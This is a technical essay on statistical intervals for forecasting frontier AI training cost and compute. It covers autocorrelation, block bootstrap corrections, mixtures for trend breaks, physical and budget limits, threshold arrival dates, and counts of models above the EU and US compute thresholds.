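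Steps like these make quarterly growth rates positively correlated, because slow and fast quarters each come in runs. In yearly data, the sign of the correlation depends on how long a chip generation lasts. If a new generation took over every second year, fast and slow years would alternate and the correlation would be negative. If chip performance keeps to a steady long-run trend despite the steps, deviations from that trend do not accumulate. Epoch AI assumed smooth hardware progress when it estimated how long a training run can usefully last, and did not expect discontinuous steps to change its conclusions much. That is probably right for a long-run average, but steps can matter more for a forecast of next year, which may start just before or just after one.

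Growth in the computing power of new chips may have slowed further since 2024. But Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant and might reflect a "lull between generations", because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next chip, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

Budgets that run over several years, like long generations, raise the correlation between neighboring changes. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, so a decision to spend more affects capacity over more than one year. If each decision raised growth equally in two consecutive years, θ would be 1 and the correlation would reach 0.5, the most that this model allows. Long construction times also let forecasters see some capacity changes in advance. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects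 Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Such plans can narrow a forecast of available capacity much more than last year's shock can, although a company may use only part of a site for any one training run.

Measurement error, by contrast, lowers the correlation between neighboring changes. If the estimate for one year is too high, the change into that year looks too large and the change out of it too small. If θ is 0.63, K is 0.4, and each year's log cost contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation falls from 0.45 to −0.05. Errors of that size are possible. In the notes to a chart of Epoch AI's compute data, Poleg warns that the estimates for recent and undisclosed models remain uncertain and may change. Finding no autocorrelation in a short series of published cost estimates is therefore little evidence about whether changes in the true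 costs are autocorrelated.

### Why slope intervals come out too narrow

Autocorrelation also makes growth-rate intervals from least squares and the ordinary bootstrap too narrow, because both methods treat deviations from the fitted trend line as independent.

For a long, evenly spaced series whose deviations have an autocorrelation of φ,

true variance of the slope ÷ variance assuming independence = (1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ)

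With φ at 0.5, the ratio is 3, so the standard error should be 1.7 times as large. Without this correction, an interval labeled 90% would contain the true growth rate only about 66% of the time.

With ten yearly points, the ratio is still about 2.8 because the slope varies 1.9 times as much as it would with independent deviations, and the variance of the remaining scatter looks about 30% smaller than it is. The scatter looks smaller because the fitted line partly follows each run of high or low values.

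A ratio of 3 would widen the published 90% interval for growth in language-model compute from 4.1–5.6 to 3.7–6.3 times a year. The interval for Cottier and colleagues' cost trend would widen from 2.0–2.9 to 1.7–3.3 times a year. Over five years, the uncertainty in the cost trend would then compound to a factor of 5.0 in either direction, instead of 2.5. Understating the slope's uncertainty matters most to forecasters who believe that cost returns to a fixed trend. With φ at 0.5, deviations from the trend contribute only a factor of 1.9, so most of these forecasters' uncertainty at five years comes from the slope.

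It is unclear whether 3 is the right ratio for these samples. They contain several models a year, and much of the scatter between them is individual, as when one developer trains a small model and another a large one in the same month. These differences don't cause autocorrelation, but scatter shared across developers does, for example when a chip shortage holds them all back. With 41 models over about eight years, as in the cost sample, the variance of the slope would triple if roughly 30% of the scatter were shared and the shared part had a yearly autocorrelation of 0.5. That share is plausible, but nobody has published an estimate of it for training cost.

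In Lafond and colleagues' cost data, about half of the ordinary regressions of log cost on log cumulative production had a Durbin–Watson statistic, a standard measure of autocorrelation in the deviations from the fitted line, below R². This related warning sign suggests that two series may appear to move together only because both wander. The statistic is roughly 2 × (1 − φ), where φ is the autocorrelation, so for a compute trend with an R² of 0.91, it would fall below R² if the autocorrelation exceeded about 0.55.

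### Corrections and their limits with ten yearly points

One way to handle autocorrelated fluctuations is to model yearly changes instead of levels, as Lafond and colleagues did. The interval on the growth rate then depends on K, the standard deviation of the yearly log changes, and θ, which sets their autocorrelation. With eight changes and K at 0.4, a θ of 0.63 widens the 90% interval only from 1.8–3.1 to 1.7–3.4 times a year. Like any random-walk interval, it is too wide if cost returns to its trend.

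An older correction, the Cochrane–Orcutt procedure, keeps the fitted trend. The analyst estimates the autocorrelation, φ, from the deviations, subtracts φ times the previous year's value from each value, and fits the line again to the results. The deviations from the new line should be nearly independent. The procedure works well if the estimate of φ is good, but ten yearly points are too few to give a good estimate. If the true autocorrelation is 0.5, the estimate from the deviations will be only about 0.1 on average, because the fitted line absorbs much of the slow movement. An analyst who trusted that estimate would raise the variance of the slope by about 20%, when the correct adjustment would nearly triple it.

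Block resampling avoids having to specify the form of the autocorrelation. Instead of single points, the analyst draws runs of consecutive ones:

1. Fit the line and keep the deviations in order of time.
2. Divide them into overlapping blocks of a fixed length, for example years 1 to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 5 and so on.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and join them until the new series is as long as the old one.
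4. Add this series to the fitted line, fit a new line, and write down its slope.
5. Repeat many times and read the interval from the percentiles of the slopes.

A block bootstrap preserves runs of high or low years within each block but breaks them where blocks join. The survey *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) favors overlapping blocks because they give smaller errors, and notes that blocks must get longer as the sample grows. It also warns that the results can be sensitive to block length and that the method does not exactly reproduce the dependence in the original data.

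These weaknesses are severe with only ten yearly points. Three-year blocks leave eight different blocks to draw from, and one in three pairs of neighboring years falls across a join between blocks, so the resampled series keeps only about two-thirds of whatever correlation the deviations had. Five-year blocks preserve more of it, but there are only six of them, and each new series uses two, so only 36 combinations are possible. Fitting the line in the first step also removes correlation that no block length can restore.

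Much longer series have the same problem, though less severely. *A self-normalized approach to confidence interval construction in time series* (2010) compares several methods on simulated series of 50 observations, with blocks of 1 to 15. Every method's intervals for the mean and the median contained the true value less often than they should have. Fifty annual observations would cover about five times as many years as any AI cost series does. Drawing blocks of models instead of years would not help much, since extra models do not lengthen the period.

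An analyst with such a short series has to assume a value for the autocorrelation between neighboring observations and should show how the interval changes with that value. For the cost trend of 2.4 times a year, the published 90% interval is 2.0 to 2.9. It becomes 1.9 to 3.1 if the autocorrelation is 0.25, 1.7 to 3.3 if it is 0.5, and 1.5 to 3.7 if it is 0.7.

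## Allowing for a slowdown or a change of trend

Suppose growth in training cost slows this year from 2.4 times a year to 1.55 times, which is half the old rate in logs. In the running example, the central forecast for year five falls from $8.0 billion to about $890 million. The random-walk 90% interval around the original forecast, with K assumed to be 0.4, runs from $920 million to $69 billion. More than half of the outcomes would fall below that interval, instead of the intended 5%.

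The interval fails because the forecaster takes both the drift and K from years of steady growth. The allowance for error in the drift covers only chance variation around a constant rate, not a change in the rate itself. The forecaster can't estimate how likely such a change is from steady years, however many there are. A longer steady record even narrows the interval, because it reduces the error in the drift.

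Forecasters have to look outside the historical series to estimate how much uncertainty a possible slowdown or change of trend adds. They can draw the date and size of a break in the trend at random, cap the forecast path at physical or financial limits, or ask experts for quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of staying below.

### Trend shifts in Swedish mortality

Life expectancy in Sweden rose by about 27 years during the twentieth century. Lundström and Qvist (2004), in *Mortality Forecasting and Trend Shifts*, found breaks in the trend around 1950 and 1980. Male life expectancy rose by 0.38 years a year between 1900 and 1950, by 0.10 until 1980 and by 0.23 until 2001. Heart and vascular disease among middle-aged men largely stopped the early progress. Less smoking and drinking, better diets and better care may explain why it resumed.

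Lundström and Qvist fitted the Lee–Carter model without using its random walk, so any interval has to be calculated from their figures. In 1950, a forecaster extending the trend of the previous fifty years would have predicted a male life expectancy of 81.2 years in 1980. Assuming yearly changes had a standard deviation of half a year, the random-walk formula gives a 90% interval of 75.4 to 87.0 years. Actual life expectancy in 1980 was 72.8 years, which is below the interval.

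The Spanish flu of 1918 could have widened that interval enough to contain the outcome. If the epidemic lowered life expectancy by five years for a single year, the fall and rebound would more than double the estimated standard deviation, and the interval would run from 68 to 94. It would contain the outcome only by luck, because an epidemic in 1918 doesn't help predict heart disease thirty years later.

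Using only recent data does not reliably solve the problem either. The table shows what a forecaster in 1980 would have predicted for 2001 by extending the average change over a short or long window.

| | Forecast from 1950–1980 | Forecast from 1900–1980 | Actual, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 74.9 | 78.6 | 77.6 |
| Women | 83.5 | 85.5 | 82.1 |

The long window works better for men, whose progress sped up again after 1980, and the short one for women, whose progress kept slowing. Lundström and Qvist lean toward the most recent 25 years for short and medium forecasts, but they also want a base period about as long as the forecast, and they call the choice a matter of judgment. Wohlfart (2006) tested forecasts on Swedish and Danish data and also found that the window's length can change the predictions a great deal.

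A straight line can fit a long series closely even if the trend changed for part of it. The Lee–Carter mortality index for Sweden is nearly straight over the whole century for both sexes, apart from 1918, although men's mortality improved little for three decades. In *Examining Structural Shifts in Mortality Using the Lee-Carter Method*, Carter and Prskawetz (2001) looked for such shifts by dividing 53 years of Austrian data into 30 overlapping periods of 24 years. Data on training cost cover too few years to do the same.

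With so few years of data, a break is hard to recognize even after it has happened. Suppose the log growth rate in the running example halved four years ago, so that the eight-year window covers four fast years and four slow ones. The estimate of K rises only from 0.40 to about 0.46. The difference between the two average growth rates is only about 1.5 times its standard error, which is weak evidence of a change. The forecaster would probably keep using the average of all eight years, and the central forecast for year five would be three times what the slower rate implies.

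In Epoch AI's data, growth in the supply of AI chips slowed after 2023. Extending the 2023 growth rate for two more years would have produced a forecast nearly six times too high.

### Mixing continued growth with slower growth

The simplest way to include a break is a mixture, in which the forecaster gives each future growth rate a probability. Suppose growth has a 70% chance of continuing at 2.4 times a year and a 30% chance of slowing at once to 1.55 times. For any cost x,

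chance of a cost below x = 0.7 × chance under continued growth + 0.3 × chance under slower growth

Each part uses the same spread as the random walk, including the errors in the drift and K. The lower end of the 90% interval is the x for which the total is 5%, and the upper end is the x for which it is 95%. After five years, the results for different weights are:

| Chance of slower growth | Lower end | Median | Upper end |
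|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $920 million | $8.0 billion | $69 billion |
| 10% | $480 million | $6.9 billion | $64 billion |
| 30% | $240 million | $4.7 billion | $53 billion |
| 50% | $170 million | $2.7 billion | $42 billion |

With a 30% probability of slower growth, the interval is asymmetric even on a log scale, extending a factor of 19 below the median and a factor of 11 above it. Changing this probability affects the lower end much more than the upper end. Raising it from 0% to 30% divides the lower end by almost four but lowers the upper end by less than a quarter. Most of the lowest 5% of outcomes come from slow-growth paths, so the probability determines how far into the slow-growth distribution the lower end reaches.

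The lower end of the interval also depends on the size of the slowdown. If the 30% chance were of growth stopping completely, the lower end would be about $30 million, well below today's cost. Neither the probability nor the size of a slowdown can be estimated from data from a steady period. These assumptions matter less for near-term forecasts, because the effect of slower growth builds up over time. At one year, a 30% chance of half-rate growth lowers the bottom of the interval only from $107 million to $87 million.

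A more realistic mixture lets the break come at any time. Epoch AI's 2022 projection of training compute, for example, drew a random end date for fast growth. Counting past breaks is one way to choose the yearly chance of a new one. Epoch AI's trend study covers about 14 years and found one slowdown in frontier compute, which suggests a chance of 7% a year. That adds up to 30% over five years, but most breaks in this mixture come partway through and have less time to lower the cost. The bottom of the five-year interval is therefore $400 million instead of $240 million.

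A single break in 14 years leaves the rate of breaks very uncertain. If breaks occur at a constant average rate, the 90% confidence interval for that rate is 0.4% to 34% a year. The rate may also change over time, since the risk presumably rises as budgets approach the limits of what companies can pay or build.

A mixture can also go wrong if it allows the trend to break in only one direction. Suppose the forecaster moves 10 percentage points of probability from continued growth to growth at 1.5 times the log rate. This faster rate is 3.7 times a year, close to the 3.5 on Epoch AI's current dashboard. The upper end of the interval more than doubles, from $53 billion to about $116 billion. Epoch AI's projections of model counts include scenarios, such as "conservative" and "aggressive", that vary the trends in both directions.

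### Capping the path at physical limits

Forecasters can use physical limits to estimate why and roughly when growth might slow. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030. It assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that a company could obtain 10% to 40% of the available chips or, for a run spread over several sites, 10% to 40% of the available power.

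| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ | 30 |
| Power across several sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | 100 |
| Chip supply | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | 50 |
| Training data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² | about 3,300 |
| Delays inside each computation | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² | about 33 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030, and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips. The range for chip supply alone spans 2.4 years of growth at 5 times a year.

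The power estimate for several sites shows why the ranges are so wide. Epoch AI started with about 40 gigawatts of data center capacity in the United States, which would reach 90 gigawatts by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Other uses would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The company with the largest share might control a third of that and devote 80% of it to one run, or about 8 gigawatts. Because AI's 30 gigawatts are what remains after subtracting other uses from the total, a 10% error in the total changes them by 30%.

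To turn these ranges into an interval, a forecaster can simulate many cost or compute paths, draw a new set of limits for each path, and stop it at the lowest limit. Using a single fixed ceiling instead would make the interval artificially narrow. The forecaster must also decide how closely the limits are related. If each of four limits has a 10% chance of binding below a certain level, the chance that at least one does is 34% if they are independent and 10% if they always move together. Cheap power, fast permits and abundant capital would probably relax several limits at once.

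Limits can also change. Epoch AI's 2024 figures imply that the company with the largest share would have about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's internal forecast is now "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. The plan may be delayed, and its sites may not all be in the United States, but it would reach that capacity about three years earlier than the 2024 central estimate. According to the 2024 analysis itself, a company willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power with three to five years' notice.

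If training compute grew 5 times a year from Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, it would reach 3.5×10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2030. That is above both power ranges and near the top of the range for chips. The record for computing power in one data center has grown more slowly, doubling every seven months since August 2024 (3.3 times a year), according to Epoch AI. Longer training runs have made up most of the difference so far, but Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely.

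Physical limits are also a weak guide to what companies will choose to spend. Epoch AI estimated what would be technically feasible but left open whether anyone would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required. A forecaster who uses only physical limits therefore leaves out slowdowns that happen because investors hold back money.

### Lead times and company budgets

Investment can slow well before it reaches a ceiling. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that companies will expand in steps, checking the returns on each one before paying for the next, and that larger steps take longer:

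| Main task | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year. At that pace a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. The same growth would take about ten years instead of five, which halves the average log growth rate. The mixture above includes the same slowdown, but for the cost of one model instead of a company's total compute.

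The delay depends on how the lead times add up. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would postpone the cluster by only about two years. Epoch AI gets five years because it assumes the delays accumulate as the company expands. The article starts with a year per tenfold increase, but its closing discussion uses eight months as the central figure and calls four months plausible.

The delay could also be smaller for other reasons. xAI completed its first Colossus data center in 122 days, whereas one to two years is more typical. Better evidence about a model's economic value could let investors commit money before they see the returns. Even if growth in total compute slows, a developer can put a larger share of it into training. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold each year for another one to two years.

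A company's spending forecasts can also suggest when a slowdown might begin. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reconstructed OpenAI's research and training compute for 2018 to 2025, then extended it to 2030 using the company's spending forecasts, as reported by a news outlet. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that growth after 2030 would stay at the 2029–2030 rate. In the resulting projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows.

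Whitfill and his co-authors used the path to forecast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Assuming that the logarithm of task length grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute, they found that agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, even though the slowdown begins only in 2028. However, the path gives only a date and a size for the slowdown, which is not enough to set an interval. It is one company's plan, with no stated probability, and the company can revise it within months. A forecaster can include the path as one branch of a mixture but still has to choose its weight.

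### Asking forecasters for quantiles

Experts can combine all these considerations in their heads and report the result as quantiles. This method assumes they have considered a break in the trend and given it a sensible weight. Public forecasts of this kind exist for training compute but are harder to find for training cost.

Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) is a question that the forecasting site kept open until March 2025. A petaFLOPS-day is 8.64×10¹⁹ FLOP. For the furthest date, apparently the end of 2030, the quartiles on Metaculus convert to:

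- lower quartile: 6×10²⁶ FLOP
- median: 6×10²⁷ FLOP
- upper quartile: 9×10²⁸ FLOP

The crowd's median forecast implies that training compute will grow only 1.6 times a year from Grok 4 until the end of 2030. At 5 times a year, a training run would reach that median in early 2027. The lower quartile is only about 20% above the compute of Grok 4, which xAI released four months after the question closed, and Epoch AI's estimate of what will be feasible is above the upper quartile. The crowd therefore considered a slowdown far more likely than any fit to past data would imply, unless many of its forecasts were out of date.

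Quartiles are also a poor basis for a 90% interval. If the lower half of the forecast is lognormal, the 5th percentile is 2.44 times as far below the median as the lower quartile is, on a log scale. This puts it at about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute of GPT-4. The compute record cannot decrease, so the fitted tail includes values that are already impossible. The upper quartile is questionable because it is exactly a billion petaFLOPS-days, which could be the edge of the scale that Metaculus offered. A forecaster who needs a 90% interval should ask experts directly for the 5th and 95th percentiles and tell them the current record.

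Experts can also estimate the chance of a break in the trend instead of the final value. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey on whether growth in effective compute, which combines physical compute with improvements in algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Both groups considered a significant acceleration in physical compute unlikely. These answers support putting a small weight on faster growth in training compute, but they don't provide a basis for choosing the weight of a slowdown.

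Experts who answer such questions have probably read the arguments about power, chips and lead times. A forecaster who takes their quantiles and then adds a separate chance of a slowdown will count the same risk twice.

### How long spending can outgrow the economy

So far, growth in spending has not slowed as predicted. In 2025, Epoch AI wrote that compute scaling was likely to slow soon and estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2 times a year. By November 2026, an entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* gave 3 times a year for OpenAI and 4 times for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI reports that the capital expenditure it tracks was $156.1 billion in the first quarter, compared with a February projection of $155.1 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study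 and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

This evidence is about spending and total compute. Public data list no run larger than Grok 4 and do not show whether individual runs have kept to the trend.

One reason to expect an eventual slowdown is that the leading developers' share of the world's AI compute can't keep rising indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than the world's.

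These shares are rough. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute of Google DeepMind, another leading developer, ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. But if the true share were half the estimate, the two companies would reach the limit only about two and a half years later, and if it were twice the estimate, about two and a half years earlier.

Once they had no room left, growth of 4 times a year would require worldwide capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even with better chips. That spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it doubled every year, it would exceed today's world output in less than seven years. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

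Compute could keep growing even if spending stayed flat, because developers would still add chips every year and the chips would keep improving. If growth in the leading developers' compute slowed from 4 times a year to 2.5 times, the rate at which new chip capacity is growing, the log growth rate would fall by about a third, less than the half assumed in the mixture.

Current spending and data centers under construction make a sharp slowdown within a year less likely, while the limits on market share and world output become important toward the end of a five-year forecast. Growth in OpenAI's reported budget also slows only from about 2028. A constant 7% yearly chance of a break is therefore probably too high for 2027 and too low for 2030.

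## Intervals for threshold dates and model counts

Rules and budgets often depend on when compute or cost will pass a fixed level. A forecaster can turn an interval for compute or cost into one for the date, but the date interval is lopsided even if the original interval is symmetric on a log scale. Regulators who set compute thresholds also need to know how many models will exceed them, and the published intervals for those counts leave out much of the uncertainty.

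### From a level to a date

In the running example, a training cost of $100 million grows by a factor of 2.4 a year. For the cost to increase tenfold, its natural log has to rise by ln 10, or 2.303. Dividing this by the drift of 0.875 a year gives 2.6 years. At the ends of the growth-rate interval, factors of 2.9 and 2.0 a year, the increase takes 2.2 and 3.3 years respectively.

Yearly shocks add more uncertainty than that. With K assumed to be 0.4, the shocks of 2.63 years have a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2.63 = 0.65 in logs. At 0.875 a year, an error of 0.65 in the level equals 0.74 years of growth. If the forecaster knows the drift,

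standard deviation of the wait = K × √(distance ÷ drift) ÷ drift

The date on which a path first reaches the threshold is its first-passage date. An ordinary forecast for year t gives the chance that cost is above $1 billion in that year. The chance that cost has already reached $1 billion is slightly higher, because some paths cross the threshold and fall back. If shocks arrive evenly through the year,

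chance of arrival by year t = Φ[(drift × t − distance) ÷ K√t] + e^(2 × drift × distance ÷ K²) × Φ[−(drift × t + distance) ÷ K√t]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term covers paths above the threshold at time t, and the second covers those that have crossed it and fallen back. After 2.63 years, the two terms are 50% and about 5.5%, so the median first-passage date is about a month earlier, at 2.5 years.

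The table gives the wait in years. The second-to-last row averages the formula over the drifts that eight yearly changes would allow. The last row also averages over the values of K that those changes would allow.

| Uncertainty included | 5% chance by | Even chance by | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-rate interval only | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Yearly shocks, known drift | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
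| Plus error in the drift | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Plus error in K | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.7 |

In every row, the interval extends further after the central estimate than before it. The time to reach a threshold is the remaining distance to it divided by the growth rate, so slow growth delays the date by more than equally unusual fast growth brings it forward. Slow growth also leaves more time for further shocks to accumulate.

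Misjudging today's cost by a factor of two moves the date by 0.8 years. A possible trend break has a larger effect, mainly on the late end of the interval. If growth has a 30% chance of running at half its log rate from the start, the interval in the second row changes from 1.6–4.0 years to about 1.7–7.1 years. If growth has more than a 5% chance of stopping permanently before cost reaches the threshold, a 90% interval has no upper limit, and the forecaster should state the chance that cost never reaches it.

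### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues started their 2024 forecast from GPT-4, which cost $40 million to train in March 2023. If costs grow 2.4 times a year, they take 3.7 years to rise 25-fold to $1 billion, so the central forecast reaches that level in November 2026. They rounded this to the start of 2027 and gave no interval for the date.

Their growth-rate interval alone would put the date between March 2026 and November 2027. A random walk with K assumed to be 0.4 widens that range to between May 2025 and July 2029, if the interval allows for error in estimating both the drift and K from eight yearly changes. Under this random walk, the chance of a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027 is about 60%. The paper's abstract is more definite, stating that the largest runs "will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027" if the trend continues.

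With less than two months to go, no public estimate appears to have reached $1 billion. The record in Poleg's chart, which runs to July 2026, is still in the hundreds of millions. The highest estimate for a single run seems to be Epoch AI's $490 million for Grok 4. One method multiplies 246 million chip-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, and another adds the hardware's loss of value to the cost of electricity. Both give $490 million, but their agreement doesn't test the least certain input, the chip-hours, which both methods use and which Epoch AI inferred largely from xAI's often vague public statements.

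When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it cost about 1.6 times as much as the trend from GPT-4 implied. If the record had grown 2.4 times a year from Grok 4's cost, it would have passed $1 billion in May 2026. A record still at $490 million in November would be about half the central forecast, but well within the random walk's interval. It would be more surprising if cost had actually not risen since Grok 4, because a year without growth is rare in the running example.

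Undisclosed runs are one explanation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in July 2024 that models then in training cost "more like a billion" dollars (Shibu, 2024, *How Much Does It Cost to Develop and Train AI?*). But in a statement that Willison (2025) published, Anthropic later said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Both statements can be true if Amodei meant other models, other companies or a broader measure of cost.

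The choice of cost measure can move the threshold date by years. Cottier and colleagues' trend for hardware purchase cost, extended from about $800 million for GPT-4, passed $1 billion in mid-2023. The forecast also concerns publicly announced models, whose costs analysts may estimate only months after release. New estimates could therefore push the record for late 2026 past $1 billion after the deadline. A forecast of a threshold date needs to name the cost measure, the source that will settle the forecast and the day to check it.

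### Bands for a whole path

Forecasters usually draw an interval for each year and join the intervals into a shaded band. In a 90% band, each year's interval has a 90% chance of containing that year's value. The chance that the band contains the whole path is lower, and it falls with each added year, because the path has to be inside every interval. Readers may assume that this chance is also 90%.

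The joint probability depends on the path model. If cost fluctuates independently around a known trend, the chance of staying inside five yearly 90% intervals is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. For a random walk with known drift and K, it is higher, about 74%, because a path near the middle of the band one year is likely to be near the middle the next. For the original interpolated paths, it is exactly 90%, because each path depends on one random target, so a path outside the interval in one year is outside it in every year.

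A forecaster can build a band for the whole path by simulation:

1. Simulate several thousand paths from the chosen model.
2. In each year of each path, divide the distance from the central forecast, in logs, by that year's standard deviation.
3. Write down the largest result for each path, ignoring its sign.
4. Find the value that 90% of these maxima stay below, and use it as the multiplier in every year.

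For five years of a random walk, the band uses a multiplier of 2.12 instead of the 1.645 used for separate intervals. In the running example with known drift and K, this raises the one-year factor from 1.9 to 2.3 and the five-year factor from 4.4 to 6.7. The band for year five then runs from $1.2 billion to $53 billion, compared with $1.8 billion to $35 billion for the separate interval.

The choice between an interval for a single year and a band for the whole path depends on the question. A company that needs to know whether it can afford a training run in 2031 should use the interval for that year. An agency that must revise its budget if cost leaves the forecast range in any year should use the band.

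### Counting the models above a threshold

The number of models above a compute threshold depends on the size of the largest run and on how many other models come close to it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts this number for two regulatory thresholds. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and the US AI Diffusion Framework, issued in January 2025, used 10²⁶ FLOP.

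They used Epoch AI's database of notable models and fitted their model to the 296 entries from 2017 to 2023. The simulation has five steps:

1. Project the total compute used for AI. Training compute in the database grew 6.3 times a year, while a separate forecast by Romeo Dean gave 3.4 for all AI work. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight, which makes 4.1, and added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.
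2. Assign 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Draw the largest model's share of training compute from a range of 5% to 50%.
4. Divide the training compute among size classes, each covering a factor of ten. Models within a factor of ten of the largest receive about 90%, the next class about 9%, and so on. The exact split depends on a parameter drawn from 0.9 to 1.1.
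5. Draw models at random within each class until they use up its compute, then count those above each threshold.

After 1,000 runs, they read off the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the cumulative count:

| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP: median (90% interval) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
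| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

A cumulative count can't fall, so dates can be read directly from the table without correcting for paths that cross a threshold and later drop below it. The median date for the hundredth model above 10²⁵ FLOP is in 2027, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2028.

Model counts depend strongly on the largest model's share of compute. In Kumar and Manning's illustration with a fixed amount of compute, a share of 5% allows about 56 models in each size class, and a share of 50% allows about five. Uncertainty about this share is also the main source of uncertainty in their forecast for thresholds that move with the frontier. They expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, with a 90% interval of 7 to 25 in 2025 and 7 to 35 in 2028. The interval widens slowly because faster growth in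 compute raises the threshold as well as the models' compute.

The noise in the first step is small compared with the disagreement it is meant to represent. It puts 90% of growth rates between 3.3 and 4.9 times a year, which excludes the historical rate of 6.3 that went into the average. Kumar and Manning do report what happens under other assumptions. Giving the two growth rates equal weight raises the 2028 median above 10²⁵ FLOP from 165 to 195. Assigning 70% to 90% of compute to training raises it to 221. If smaller models receive a much larger share of compute, as they might if the database misses many of them, the median is 359, which is above the top of the main 90% interval. (For a milder version of that last assumption, the paper prints the same counts as for the larger training share, which is probably a copying error.)

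### The retrodiction for 2020 to 2023

To validate their intervals, Kumar and Manning ran the simulation for 2020 to 2023 and compared the results with the actual counts, a test they call a retrodiction. The 90% intervals contained all 12 counts above fixed thresholds and all 12 near the frontier. They describe this as considerable evidence that the forecast intervals will capture future counts.

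The simulation used data from the years it retrodicted. Kumar and Manning fitted their model to data from 2017–2023 and took the range for the split between size classes from the same years. They set the upper limit for the largest model's share at 50% to accommodate GPT-3, which used 46% of the recorded training compute in 2020, and chose the lower limit with the 15% share in 2022 in mind. A forecaster at the end of 2019 would not have known either share. The retrodiction shows that the simulation can reproduce the counts with suitable inputs, but not how often intervals made in advance would have contained them.

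The paper doesn't state which compute totals the retrodiction used, so the retrodiction also may not have tested the growth rate. If it used the actual totals, it left out an important source of uncertainty for 2028. It also drew the largest model's share from a uniform distribution, whereas the forecast for 2025 to 2028 uses a lognormal distribution that favors smaller shares and so produces more models.

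Even without these problems, 24 hits would be weaker evidence than they seem. In four of the 12 cells for fixed thresholds, the actual count was zero and the interval was zero to zero. The counts in the other cells overlap, since a model above 10²⁵ FLOP also counts toward the lower thresholds and stays in the cumulative total in later years. Some counts were barely inside their intervals, such as the nine models above 10²³ FLOP in 2021, for which the interval was 8 to 27.

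Kumar and Manning also compare their median of 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 with the 24 that Epoch AI had found. They didn't fit their forecasting model to 2024 data, so this is a better test, but they did set the size of that year's largest model to the recorded value for GPT-4o.

### Intervals inside scenarios

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes an interactive tool for the same kind of forecast. The tool first calculates the compute of each year's largest training run from investment, hardware performance per dollar and training time. It then draws the year's other models from the historical distribution of compute relative to the largest run.

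Three of the six inputs differ between a conservative, a median and an aggressive scenario:

| Scenario | Hardware cost of the largest run, 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Of these, above 10% of the largest run | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

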